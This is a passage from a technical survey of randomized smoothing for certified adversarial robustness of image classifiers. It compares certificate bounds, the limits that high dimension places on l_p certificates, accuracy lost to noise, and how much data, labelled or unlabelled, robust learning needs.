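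labelled examples in the realizable and agnostic settings, respectively. The learner is proper. The realizable bound still contains a term $1/\varepsilon^2$, which dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small.

For $v = 100$, $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agnostic bound is about 15 million labelled examples with 46,000 copies of each, ignoring constants. But a million examples with one copy each are enough when $K = 1$, because the loss is then the average noise error. Several copies become useful when the learner must find the worst of several distributions, because the largest of several rough estimates tends to be too high.

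### What total variation distance loses

To apply their theorem to randomized smoothing, Ahmadi and colleagues let $\mathcal U(x)$ contain the Gaussian around every point within distance $r$ of $x$. There are infinitely many of these Gaussians, so the learner trains only on the one around $x$, and the error bound includes the total variation distance between that Gaussian and the others. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the training loss is zero, the average worst noise error within distance $r$ is at most this distance plus $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the bound also includes the training loss.

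They leave the distance as an unspecified function of the radius, but for two Gaussians there is a simple formula. The event that best separates them is the half-space whose boundary lies midway between the centres, which gives

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

At $r = \sigma$ this is 0.38, so even with unlimited data and no errors on noisy copies of clean inputs, the bound on the worst noise error would never fall below 38%.

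Much of this is unnecessary. By the half-space argument behind the certificate, if the noise error at $x$ is $q$, the noise error anywhere within distance $r$ is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma)$. For $q = 1\%$, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Radius | Total variation distance | Worst noise error, by total variation | Worst noise error, by the half-space argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.20 | 21% | 3.4% |
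| $\sigma$ | 0.38 | 39% | 9.2% |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |

At $2\sigma$, the total variation bound no longer guarantees that the correct label wins the vote, but the certificate still applies. The two differ most when the noise error is small. The total variation bound allows an event to have probability zero around $x$ and 38% around $x'$, which is impossible for two Gaussians.

The same improvement carries over to averages. The function $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma)$ is concave in $q$, so the average worst noise error is at most its value at the average noise error. One can therefore replace the additive bound of Ahmadi and colleagues with

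$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb E[q(x)]\big) + \frac r\sigma\Big),$$

which does go to zero as the average noise error does.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The bound of Ahmadi and colleagues limits the probability that the base classifier $h$ mislabels one noisy copy of an adversarially altered input. A smoothed classifier makes a mistake only when at least half of the noisy copies get the wrong label, so by Markov's inequality its robust error is at most twice that probability. At $r = \sigma$ with an average noise error of 1%, this bounds the robust error by 79% using total variation and by 18% using the improved formula. Applying the certificate to each input before averaging, as in the Markov bound on certified error, gives 6.3%.

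The bounds of Robey and colleagues and of Raman and colleagues also concern the noise errors of a base classifier chosen from $H$. With Gaussian noise, they become bounds on the smoothed classifier's certified error. Any upper bound on its certified error is also an upper bound on its robust error.

The impossibility result does not transfer in the same way, because a smoothed classifier can be robust even where its certificate is too small to show it. Suppose that every shared region in the Gaussian version of the construction, with $r = \sigma$, is a ball centred on its input. Moving the input away from the centre only lowers the share of noisy copies that land in the ball, and the private regions are too small to change the vote. Every smoothed hypothesis then has zero robust error at radius $\sigma$, although a proper learner's certified error at that radius can be 1/4 or more.

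## What more training data cannot repair: dimension and lost accuracy

With unlimited training data, a learner finds the best base classifier in its class, and every term that contains $m$ disappears from the bounds. The certified error can still be high, for two reasons. In high dimension, the noise moves an input much farther than the certificate reaches, so the base classifier has to classify points far from an input correctly to get even a small certified radius there. Smoothing also turns some correct predictions into errors.

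### Long noise and short certificates

Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. When $d$ is large, the standard deviation of that length is only about $0.71\sigma$. Saremi and Srivastava (2020) therefore picture the noisy copies of an input as points spread evenly over a sphere in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves it by about 27.7, which is the distance between a uniformly mid-grey image and a black one. The largest radius that 100,000 noise draws can certify is about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 here.

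The robust learners discussed earlier guarantee that a classifier is correct everywhere within some distance $R_0$ of most inputs. The following derivation, which is not a published theorem, gives the Gaussian certificate that this guarantee alone provides. Suppose $h$ is correct everywhere within $R_0$ of $x$ and we know nothing about it farther away. In the worst case, every noisy copy outside the ball votes for the wrong label. A certificate of radius $z\sigma$ allows a noise error of at most $\Phi(-z)$, so all but that share of the copies must land inside the ball. This requires $R_0$ to be at least about $\sigma(\sqrt d + z/\sqrt2)$. With the largest $\sigma$ that satisfies this condition,

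$$\text{certified radius} = z\sigma \approx \frac{z\,R_0}{\sqrt d + z/\sqrt 2}.$$

| $z$ | Share of copies allowed outside the ball | Certified radius, $d = 3{,}072$ | Certified radius, $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | $0.018R_0$ | $0.0026R_0$ |
| 2 | 2.3% | $0.035R_0$ | $0.0051R_0$ |
| 3 | 0.13% | $0.052R_0$ | $0.0077R_0$ |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | $0.065R_0$ | $0.0097R_0$ |

At best, the certified radius is about a fifteenth of $R_0$ for CIFAR-10 and a hundredth for ImageNet. The noise draws limit $z$. If one knew the noise error exactly, a smaller $\sigma$ would give a much larger certified radius. For $d = 3{,}072$, setting $\sigma = R_0/(2\sqrt d)$ would give a radius of $0.64R_0$, but the noise error would be around $10^{-1076}$, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

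The bound on $m$ can therefore be independent of dimension while the required radius still depends on it. Montasser's bagged vote learns to be correct within $R_0$ of most inputs from order $v/\varepsilon$ examples, whatever $d$ is, while the perturb-and-smooth bound has a factor exponential in $d$. But for the bagged vote's guarantee to give Gaussian certificates of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, $R_0$ has to be about 7.7. Some hypothesis must then be correct within 7.7 of nearly every image, which is possible only if images with different labels lie more than 15 apart. If no such hypothesis exists, more examples do not help.

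Real smoothed networks do better than this worst case because they only need to label most noisy copies of an image correctly, not every point in a ball around it. A network trained on noisy images can do this at a distance where an adversary could easily find a mistake.

The certificate also understates how robust the smoothed classifier is. In the last row of the table for CIFAR-10, $\sigma\sqrt d$ is about $0.95R_0$. The noise is almost perpendicular to the adversary's move, so moving $x$ by $s$ puts the noisy copies about $\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2 d}$ from the original input. Most of them stay inside the ball until $s$ reaches about $0.30R_0$, which is 4.6 times the certified radius. The certified radius is smaller because it depends only on the vote share, and a half-space with the same vote share would lose its majority at $0.065R_0$.

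### Adversaries that change every pixel

The square root of $d$ matters even more when the adversary can change every pixel a little. The $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation $z$ is $(\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For $p = 2$ this is Euclidean length, and as $p$ grows it approaches the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any one coordinate. A perturbation with $\ell_p$ norm $r$, for $p \ge 2$, can have Euclidean length up to $r\,d^{1/2-1/p}$, so the Gaussian certificate gives an $\ell_p$ radius of

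$$\frac{\sigma}{2\,d^{1/2-1/p}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Converting a Euclidean certificate to $\ell_\infty$ means dividing its radius by $\sqrt d$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of the vote for the top class, the certificate covers a change of about 5/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet it covers 0.76/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 proved that, for $p > 2$, no choice of noise stops the certified radius from shrinking as the dimension grows.

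The simplest proof is in Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a symmetric distribution, variance $\sigma^2$ and continuous support. Take a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates. The noise changes this sum by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, because independent changes mostly cancel. An adversary who raises every coordinate by $t$ changes the sum by $td$. The adversary's change therefore overtakes the noise once $t$ is a few times $\sigma/\sqrt d$. Working this out with Chebyshev's inequality, they showed that for $p_A \ge 1/2$ no certificate based on $p_A$ and $p_B$ can exceed

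$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\,d^{1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

With two labels and a vote of 99%, this bound is $7.1\sigma/d^{1/2-1/p}$. Gaussian noise achieves $2.3\sigma/d^{1/2-1/p}$, so another distribution could improve on it by at most a factor of about three. For distributions with density proportional to $e^{-(|z|/b)^q}$ in each coordinate, with $q \ge 1$, a stronger bound stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius even as the vote approaches unanimity.

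Some noise distributions certify much smaller radii. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise on a cube can certify an $\ell_p$ radius of at most $2\sqrt3\,\sigma/d^{1-1/p}$, even when the vote is unanimous. For $d = 3{,}072$, the Euclidean radius is at most about $0.06\sigma$, compared with the $1.35\sigma$ that uniform noise in a ball can certify.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, as long as every input gets the same one. Suppose that, for every possible base classifier, a lead of more than $\Delta$ in vote share guarantees that the prediction stays the same within $\ell_p$ distance $r$. They first show that shifting the noise by any such perturbation can change its distribution by at most $\Delta$ in total variation, since otherwise some base classifier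 would detect the shift and change its vote. For $p \ge 2$ it follows that the noise $\xi$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,\|\xi\|_2^2 \ge \frac{r^2 d^{\,2-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}.$$

For $p > 2$, the noise variance in at least 99% of the coordinates must grow like $d^{1-2/p}$, which is $d$ for $\ell_\infty$. For ImageNet with $r = 8/255$ and a lead of 50 percentage points, the inequality requires an average standard deviation of at least 0.61 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant is loose, since Gaussian noise would need $\sigma \approx 18$, but even 0.61 would obscure most of an image.

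Large noise does not by itself prove that the smoothed classifier is useless. Yang and colleagues closed this gap by adding a weak accuracy condition. Their theorem allows the noise distribution to vary with the input in any way, and it covers every scheme with two properties:

1. Whatever the base classifier, a label with at least $\frac12 + s$ of the vote at $x$ keeps at least half of it at every point within distance $\tau$.
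2. For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least $\ell$.

A scheme without the second property blurs two distant inputs so thoroughly that no classifier can tell them apart. Yang and colleagues proved that there are universal constants $c$ and $K$ such that, whenever $s/\ell < c$,

$$\tau \le K\left(\frac{s}{\ell}\right)^{1/4}\frac{1}{C_2}.$$

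Here $C_2$ is the cotype-2 constant of the norm, the smallest number for which

$$\mathbb E\,\Big\|\sum_j \pm x_j\Big\| \ge \frac{1}{C_2}\Big(\sum_j \|x_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

holds for all finite lists of vectors with random signs. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $d$ unit moves, one along each coordinate, always add up to a move of size 1, while the root of the sum of their squares is $\sqrt d$. So $C_2$ is at least $\sqrt d$, and $\tau$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. For a general $\ell_p$ norm the limit is of order $\min(1, d^{1/p-1/2})$, and Gaussian noise attains it up to constants.

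The condition $s/\ell < c$ means the theorem applies only to votes fairly close to one half. For nearly unanimous votes, Kumar and colleagues' bound is more informative, although it requires independent noise.

None of these theorems limits how large $\sigma$ can be, and Cohen and colleagues argued that a classifier can tolerate more noise in images with higher resolution. Averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the noise, so an image with four times as many pixels should allow twice the $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ can grow like $\sqrt d$ without any loss of accuracy, the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays constant as the dimension grows.

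Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. At $\sigma = 0.12$, higher resolution made the base classifier so much more accurate on noisy images that the certified radii grew even for $p > 2$. But from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many coordinates, the median Euclidean radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ hardly increased, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius fell by almost the full factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$. ImageNet also has a thousand categories instead of ten, so the task changes along with the dimension. But people usually collect larger images because the task needs the detail, and in that case the extra pixels add information.

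### Certificates that use more than the vote share

The limits on the radius apply to certificates that use only the vote shares at $x$. Measuring more about the base classifier can rule out the worst-case half-space that makes the standard certificate conservative.

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure how often the base classifier is correct under a second noise distribution, confined to a ball around the input $x$. A half-space with its boundary a few $\sigma$ from $x$ would cut through this ball and produce errors there. If the base classifier makes no errors in the ball, such a half-space cannot be limiting its robustness.

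Their theorem assumes that $h$ is correct on almost every point within distance $T$ of $x$, where a fixed share of Gaussian noise is shorter than $T$. In high dimension $T$ is therefore close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. The voting noise has the same average squared length as the Gaussian, but its length varies widely instead of staying near $\sigma\sqrt d$. For sufficiently large $d$, the certified radius is then at least

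$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

This theorem makes the same assumption as the derivation above, with $T$ in place of $R_0$, so the results can be compared directly. The standard certificate gives a radius of about $3.8R_0/\sqrt d$, and double sampling guarantees $0.02R_0$ in any sufficiently high dimension. The guaranteed radius is larger only above roughly 36,000 dimensions, so the theorem guarantees a gain of about a factor of two for ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10. The theorem also assumes exact vote shares, and no finite number of draws can confirm that a ball contains no errors. With realistic numbers of draws, Li and colleagues still report larger radii than the standard certificate gives on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

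The slope of the vote share also gives information about the base classifier. If the vote share hardly changes as the input moves, the base classifier cannot be a half-space. Li and colleagues call the gains from measuring the slope marginal and note that the measurement takes many noise draws. Yang and colleagues mention a method that uses many statistics of the base classifier but runs about 100 times slower than one that uses the vote share alone.

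Another approach is to make the noisy copies look more like real inputs. Saremi and Srivastava pass each copy through a denoiser before classifying it. The denoiser acts after the noise is added, so it counts as part of the base classifier and the usual certificate applies. By combining this with adversarial training, they certified 95% of handwritten digit images at radius 1 and 81% at radius 1.5. They also proved that denoising can give a linear classifier a certified radius larger than its original margin. In their example with Gaussian data, however, denoising only shifts the linear classifier's boundary, so the radius grows for inputs on one side and shrinks by the same amount for inputs on the other.

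One could also discard noisy copies that do not look like valid inputs. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that if the kept copies are exactly those in a fixed convex set, the ordinary radius formula remains valid when applied to their vote shares. For other sets, the formula can fail. In one of their examples with $\sigma = 1$, a filter keeps only the copies that the classifier labels with more than 90% confidence. The formula gives a radius of 0.19 at an input where the label changes 0.1 away.

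A certificate that works for every fixed filter computes each label's share out of all copies, including the discarded ones. Suppose the filter discards 90% of the copies, and one label gets 90% of those kept while its rival gets 10%. Their shares of all copies are then 9% and 1%, which give a radius of $0.49\sigma$ instead of the $1.28\sigma$ computed from the kept copies alone. Khilji and colleagues also proved that the shares among kept copies alone don't guarantee any positive radius that holds for all possible filters.

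The dependence on $\sqrt d$ remains in the convex case. The cube of legal pixel values is convex, so we can draw each noisy pixel from a normal distribution truncated to $[0, 1]$. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.5$, this reduces the typical length of the noise from 27.7 to 15.0, but the length still grows like $\sqrt d$.

### Regions that smoothing erases

Smoothing can reduce accuracy even when the base classifier is perfect. Suppose $h$ returns 1 inside a ball of radius $R$ and 0 outside. Most noisy copies of the centre stay in the ball only if $\sigma$ is below about $R/\sqrt d$. With more noise, the smoothed classifier never returns 1. For $d = 3{,}072$, this happens to a ball of radius 10 at about $\sigma = 0.18$. For a band between two parallel planes, only the noise across the band matters, so the band vanishes once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.74 times its width, whatever the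 dimension. High dimension therefore harms regions that are narrow in many directions.

A different base classifier can sometimes restore the region. If $h$ returns 1 on a larger ball of radius $\sqrt{R^2 + \sigma^2 d}$, the smoothed classifier returns 1 on almost exactly the original ball. For $R = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the larger ball has a radius of 29.5. The base classifier then has to misclassify the huge region between the two balls, and training on clean data does not reward those errors.

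Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, find that this shrinkage affects some classes much more than others. They trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images and smoothed them at the same noise level. The average certified radius in the table is over all images, with wrongly classified images counted as zero.

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
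|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

More noise keeps increasing the certified radius of the images that are still classified correctly, but beyond $\sigma = 0.5$ the lost accuracy cancels the gain. The losses also vary by class. In one comparison, raising $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 1 reduced accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at $\sigma = 1$.

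Without noise in training, the collapse happens at a much smaller $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero and one had 98%, which suggests that the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label. Some of this collapse happens because the network was never trained on noisy images, not because of the shape of the regions.

Training on noisy data does not always solve the problem, even with unlimited data. Mohapatra and colleagues give an example on a line. Half the data are at 0 with label 1. Nearly all the rest are very close by on the left with label 2, and a few lie far to the right, also with label 2. Two thresholds separate the labels perfectly. With enough noise, the two nearby groups blur together and the smoothed classifier gives both the label of the slightly larger one, so it gets all of class 1 right and almost all of class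 2 wrong. When the data span an interval of length 1, this happens at a $\sigma$ of about 0.7, within the range people use for images.

One response is to use less noise for inputs in narrow regions. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate stays valid when $\sigma$ depends on the input, provided $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. The method performs well at both small and large radii, which a single noise level does not. The dimension limits on $\ell_p$ certificates still apply, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues also covers noise that varies with the input.

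### Fewer possible labellings

Gao and colleagues use a simplified model of training on noisy data to derive a critical noise level, above which a learner can no longer fit every labelling of its training set.

Let $Q$ be a finite set of $N$ inputs that the original class can label in every possible way. For each labelling, the noisy version of the classifier labels every point $x$ by a weighted vote over $Q$. The label of each input $x'$ in $Q$ has weight $n_\sigma(x - x')$, the density of the noise that would move $x'$ to $x$. This stand-in for smoothing is easier to analyse because it depends only on the inputs in $Q$ and their labels, not on how $h$ behaves between them.

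An input is sure to keep its own label if its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others:

$$n_\sigma(0) > \sum_{x' \in Q,\; x' \ne x} n_\sigma(x - x').$$

If this inequality holds for every $x$ in $Q$, the noisy class can still produce all the labellings. As $\sigma$ grows, the densities of different inputs overlap more, and at some critical noise level the inequality fails for some $x$. If that input has one label and all the others have the opposite label, the others outweigh it, so the noisy class can no longer produce this labelling.

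For example, if all $N$ inputs lie at distance $D$ from each other and the noise is Gaussian, the critical level is

$$\sigma = \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\ln(N-1)}}.$$

The critical level is $D/3.7$ for 1,001 inputs and $D/4.7$ for 50,000. It falls as the number of inputs grows because each input must be distinguished from more neighbours.

Gao and colleagues then apply the standard bound for a finite class in the realizable setting, which requires about

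$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Noise above the critical level reduces $|H|$ and therefore the bound. If the true labelling survives, the learner may need fewer examples and can still reach zero error. If noise has removed the true labelling, some error remains however many examples the learner sees. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies without knowing the true labels.

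The saving may also be tiny. The theorem guarantees only that at least one labelling disappears, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of labellings. Even losing half of them saves $\ln 2/\varepsilon$ examples, or about 69 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To halve the bound, noise would have to reduce, for example, $2^{1000}$ labellings to about $2^{500}$.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. They gave handwritten digits completely random labels and trained a network on them 30 times at each noise level. Without noise, the network memorized every label. As the noise increased, its training accuracy fell while its test accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank only because the network fitted the training set less well.

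### When training on noisy data helps

Pal and Sulam compare clean and noisy training under the assumption of a perfect learner, so their results describe the effects that remain with unlimited data. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the training noise and $\beta$ that of the smoothing noise.

The result depends on the interference distance, which is the distance between separate regions with label 1. The negative theorem uses uniform noise in balls and a family of problems in which these regions are also balls. If both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are smaller than the gaps between the regions, the noise around one region never reaches another. Training noise then shrinks each region, smoothing shrinks it further, and the smoothed classifier has a strictly higher error than it would have after training on clean data.

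Noisy training can help when the gaps are small, as an example on a line with the structure of Pal and Sulam's construction shows. The label is 1 from 0 to 4 and from 5 to 9, and 0 everywhere else, with the data spread evenly between 0 and 9. Smoothing adds uniform noise of up to 8.5 in either direction, so each vote covers an interval of length 17. Label 1 occupies only 8 units in total, less than half of any such interval, so the smoothed version of the perfect classifier returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on 89% of the data.

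Suppose we now train on data with uniform noise of up to 1.5 in either direction. At any point in the gap between 4 and 5, two thirds of the surrounding interval of length 3 has label 1, so the best classifier for noisy data assigns label 1 throughout the gap. Label 1 then covers 9 units, just over half of 17, and the smoothed classifier returns 1 throughout the data. It is wrong only in the gap, which contains 11% of the data. If the gap were wider than 1.5, training with noise would not fill it and so would not help.

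This improvement is only in ordinary error. The vote is so close that no input has a certified radius above 0.5.

In a synthetic experiment, Pal and Sulam placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100-by-100 square and varied the minimum gap between them. At the smoothing levels they tried, noisy training reduced the error only when the gap was less than 3 and the smoothing was strong enough. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they trained networks at many noise levels between 0 and 1, and some training noise always gave a lower error than none.

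This is only indirect evidence that real images have small gaps between regions of the same class. A real network trained on clean images may also fail on noisy ones simply because it has never seen any, which the assumption of a perfect learner rules out. Nobody has an efficient way to measure the interference distance of a real data set, so in practice researchers still have to choose the training noise by trying several levels.

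## Smoothed neural networks: how much data they need

Researchers also rely on trial and error to find out whether more training images would raise a network's certified accuracy. The worst-case bounds give little guidance because they apply to the hardest possible distribution, and photographs don't come from that distribution. On an easier distribution, robust learning may need many times more examples than ordinary learning.

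### A distribution on which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model of data. The label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\mu + \tau g,$$

where $g$ is a standard normal vector and $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ that the learner does not know. The coordinates of $\mu$ have size about 1. The spread $\tau$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimension each single coordinate of an input consists almost entirely of noise.

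The learner averages its examples to get $w = \frac1m\sum_i y_i x_i$ and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. For $m = 1$, the coordinates of $w$ are as noisy as those of the input. But in the sum $w^\top x$ over $d$ coordinates, the contributions of $\mu$ add up to about $d$, while the noise mostly cancels, leaving only about $\tau^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\tau \le c\,d^{1/4}$ for a certain constant $c$, one example is enough for an error of at most 1%, with high probability.

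An adversary that can change every coordinate by up to $t$ can lower the score by $t\sum_j |w_j|$ by pushing each coordinate against the sign of the matching coordinate of $w$. The noise does not cancel in this sum. With one training example the sum is about $0.8\,\tau d$, so the adversary overcomes the signal of $d$ once $t$ exceeds about $1.25/\tau$. Averaging $m$ examples divides the noise in $w$ by $\sqrt m$, and the classifier becomes robust once $m$ is of order $t^2\tau^2$, which is of order $t^2\sqrt d$.

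For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 6$, a direct calculation gives these typical values:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error, $t = 0.25$ | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.007% | 31% | 23 |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 0.6% | 35 |
| 12 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 50 |
| unlimited | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 100 |

The difference between one example and five is small in absolute terms, but it grows with the dimension. For $d = 10^8$ and $\tau = 60$, one example still gives an ordinary error of 0.3%, but reaching a robust error of 1% takes about 170 examples.

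No other learner can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when $m$ is below a constant times $t^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learner has an expected robust error of nearly one half. In the proof, they draw $\mu$ at random, with standard normal coordinates. After $m$ examples, the best estimate of $\mu$ is some vector $\bar z$. Given those examples, new inputs with label 1 follow a Gaussian distribution centered at $\bar z$, and those with label $-1$ follow an equally wide one centered at $-\bar z$. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $t$, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from every input with label 1 and add it to every input with label $-1$. The two distributions are then identical, and no classifier can do better than chance. The coordinates of $\bar z$ typically have size $\sqrt{m/(\tau^2+m)}$, and the largest of $d$ such coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times larger,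 which produces the logarithm in the bound.

This theorem concerns changes to every coordinate, whereas Gaussian smoothing certifies Euclidean distance. The same proof works for Euclidean distance and becomes simpler, although Schmidt and colleagues did not carry it out. An adversary with Euclidean radius $t\sqrt d$ can shift both clouds to the origin if the length of $\bar z$ is at most $t\sqrt d$, which is the case until $m$ reaches about

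$$\frac{t^2\tau^2}{1-t^2}.$$

For $\tau = 6$ and a radius of 50, that is 12 examples. Smoothing certifies exactly the margin of a linear classifier, so the last column of the table is also the median certified radius. It reaches 50 at 12 examples, so in this model smoothing the averaged classifier uses the data about as well as any method could. One example is enough for an accurate classifier, but its certificates are only a sixth as large as with unlimited data.

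The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), which retell the result for the averaged classifier, conclude that training a robust model is "data-hungry". A second model by Schmidt and colleagues shows that this depends on the distribution. In that model every coordinate is 1 or $-1$ and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithms, to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or $-1$ undoes every change smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. Scans of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training examples it needed for robust accuracy on them. The step made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

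### Why the worst-case theorems still hold

The 2026 theorems are consistent with a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$ here because they compare only worst cases, and the Gaussian model is very easy to learn. Linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions have $v = 10{,}001$, so the worst-case bounds for ordinary and robust learning at 1% error are both about a million examples, ignoring constants. On Gaussian data, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs five.

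A bound of a million examples is consistent with both numbers. On such an easy distribution, requiring robustness can multiply the number of examples needed by any factor that keeps the total below the worst-case bound.

### Labels for a few, inputs for the rest

In the Gaussian model, the additional examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for self-training, an old method with three steps:

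1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train again on these inputs with their guessed labels.

The model is scaled so that $m_0$ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. Supervised learning then reaches a robust error of 0.1% with $4t^2\sqrt{d/m_0}$ times as many labelled examples. Self-training reaches the same error with only $m_0$ labelled examples and $288\,t^2\sqrt{d/m_0}$ times as many unlabelled inputs. This is 72 times as many inputs as in the supervised bound, but far fewer labels when $d$ is large.

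Wrong guesses do little harm because they shorten the average without changing its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction of $w$. If two thirds of the guessed labels are right, the right ones contribute $\frac23\mu$ and the wrong ones $-\frac13\mu$, so the new average is about $\frac13\mu$ plus noise that vanishes as the number of inputs grows. The semi-supervised tolerant learner uses labelled and unlabelled data in a similar way, but it has to try every labelling of its unlabelled inputs, while self-training tries one.

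Irrelevant inputs are more harmful than wrong labels. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise, the total number needed grows like $1/\alpha^2$. If one input in five is relevant, the total grows by a factor of 25.

### Certified accuracy with ten times as many images

Carmon and colleagues then tried self-training on real images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which its makers selected and labelled by hand from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. To find more such images, Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognize the ten categories and an eleventh category for everything else. They removed near-copies of test images from the large collection, then took the 50,000 images for each of the ten categories that the network classified with the most confidence. A separate network with 96% test accuracy supplied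 the guessed labels.

The base classifier was a large network trained with a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and a noisy copy of it. Training and the vote both used noise with $\sigma = 0.25$. Adding the 500,000 images increased certified accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points across radii. At radius 0.435, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%.

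The network with more data also trained for eight times as many steps, but this probably does not explain the gain, because training the baseline two or four times longer did not improve it. Two popular ways of making altered copies of the existing images clearly improve ordinary accuracy, but they left certified accuracy essentially unchanged. The new images therefore contained information that the original 50,000 did not.

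Carmon and colleagues also varied the amount and quality of the data:

- With 100,000 additional images instead of 500,000, the gain was roughly half as large.
- With labels for only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 images and all 500,000 unlabelled ones, the network still exceeded the certified accuracy of the baseline, which had 50,000 labels.
- When only 20% of the added images were relevant, certified accuracy fell below that of training without them. At 50% there was a noticeable gain, and at 80% it was close to the full gain.

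The first of these results covers only three dataset sizes, too few to extrapolate from. If the excess error fell like $1/\sqrt m$, as in the agnostic bounds, the gain at radius 0.435 would imply that unlimited data brings certified accuracy to about 66%. But 100,000 images should then have given 60% of the gain, and they gave half. A slower decline that fits the observed gain puts the limit near 77%. Carmon and colleagues also warn that the best training settings change with the amount of data, which makes the trend hard to judge.

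Their most direct test of labelled data used SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. It has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. Adding the easier images without their labels increased both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels added at most one more point. Nearly all of the benefit came from the inputs rather than the labels, as in the Gaussian model.

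Salman and colleagues used the same 500,000 images with a different training method. For each training image, they searched for a small perturbation that lowers the smoothed network's average score for the correct label, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. They also tried pretraining on ImageNet before training on CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four radii, in per cent, using the best network for each radius.

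| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 7 |
| Perturbed noisy images | 73 | 58 | 38 | 18 |
| The same, with ImageNet first | 80 | 62 | 38 | 19 |
| The same, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 40 | 19 |
| The same, with both | 81 | 63 | 37 | 18 |

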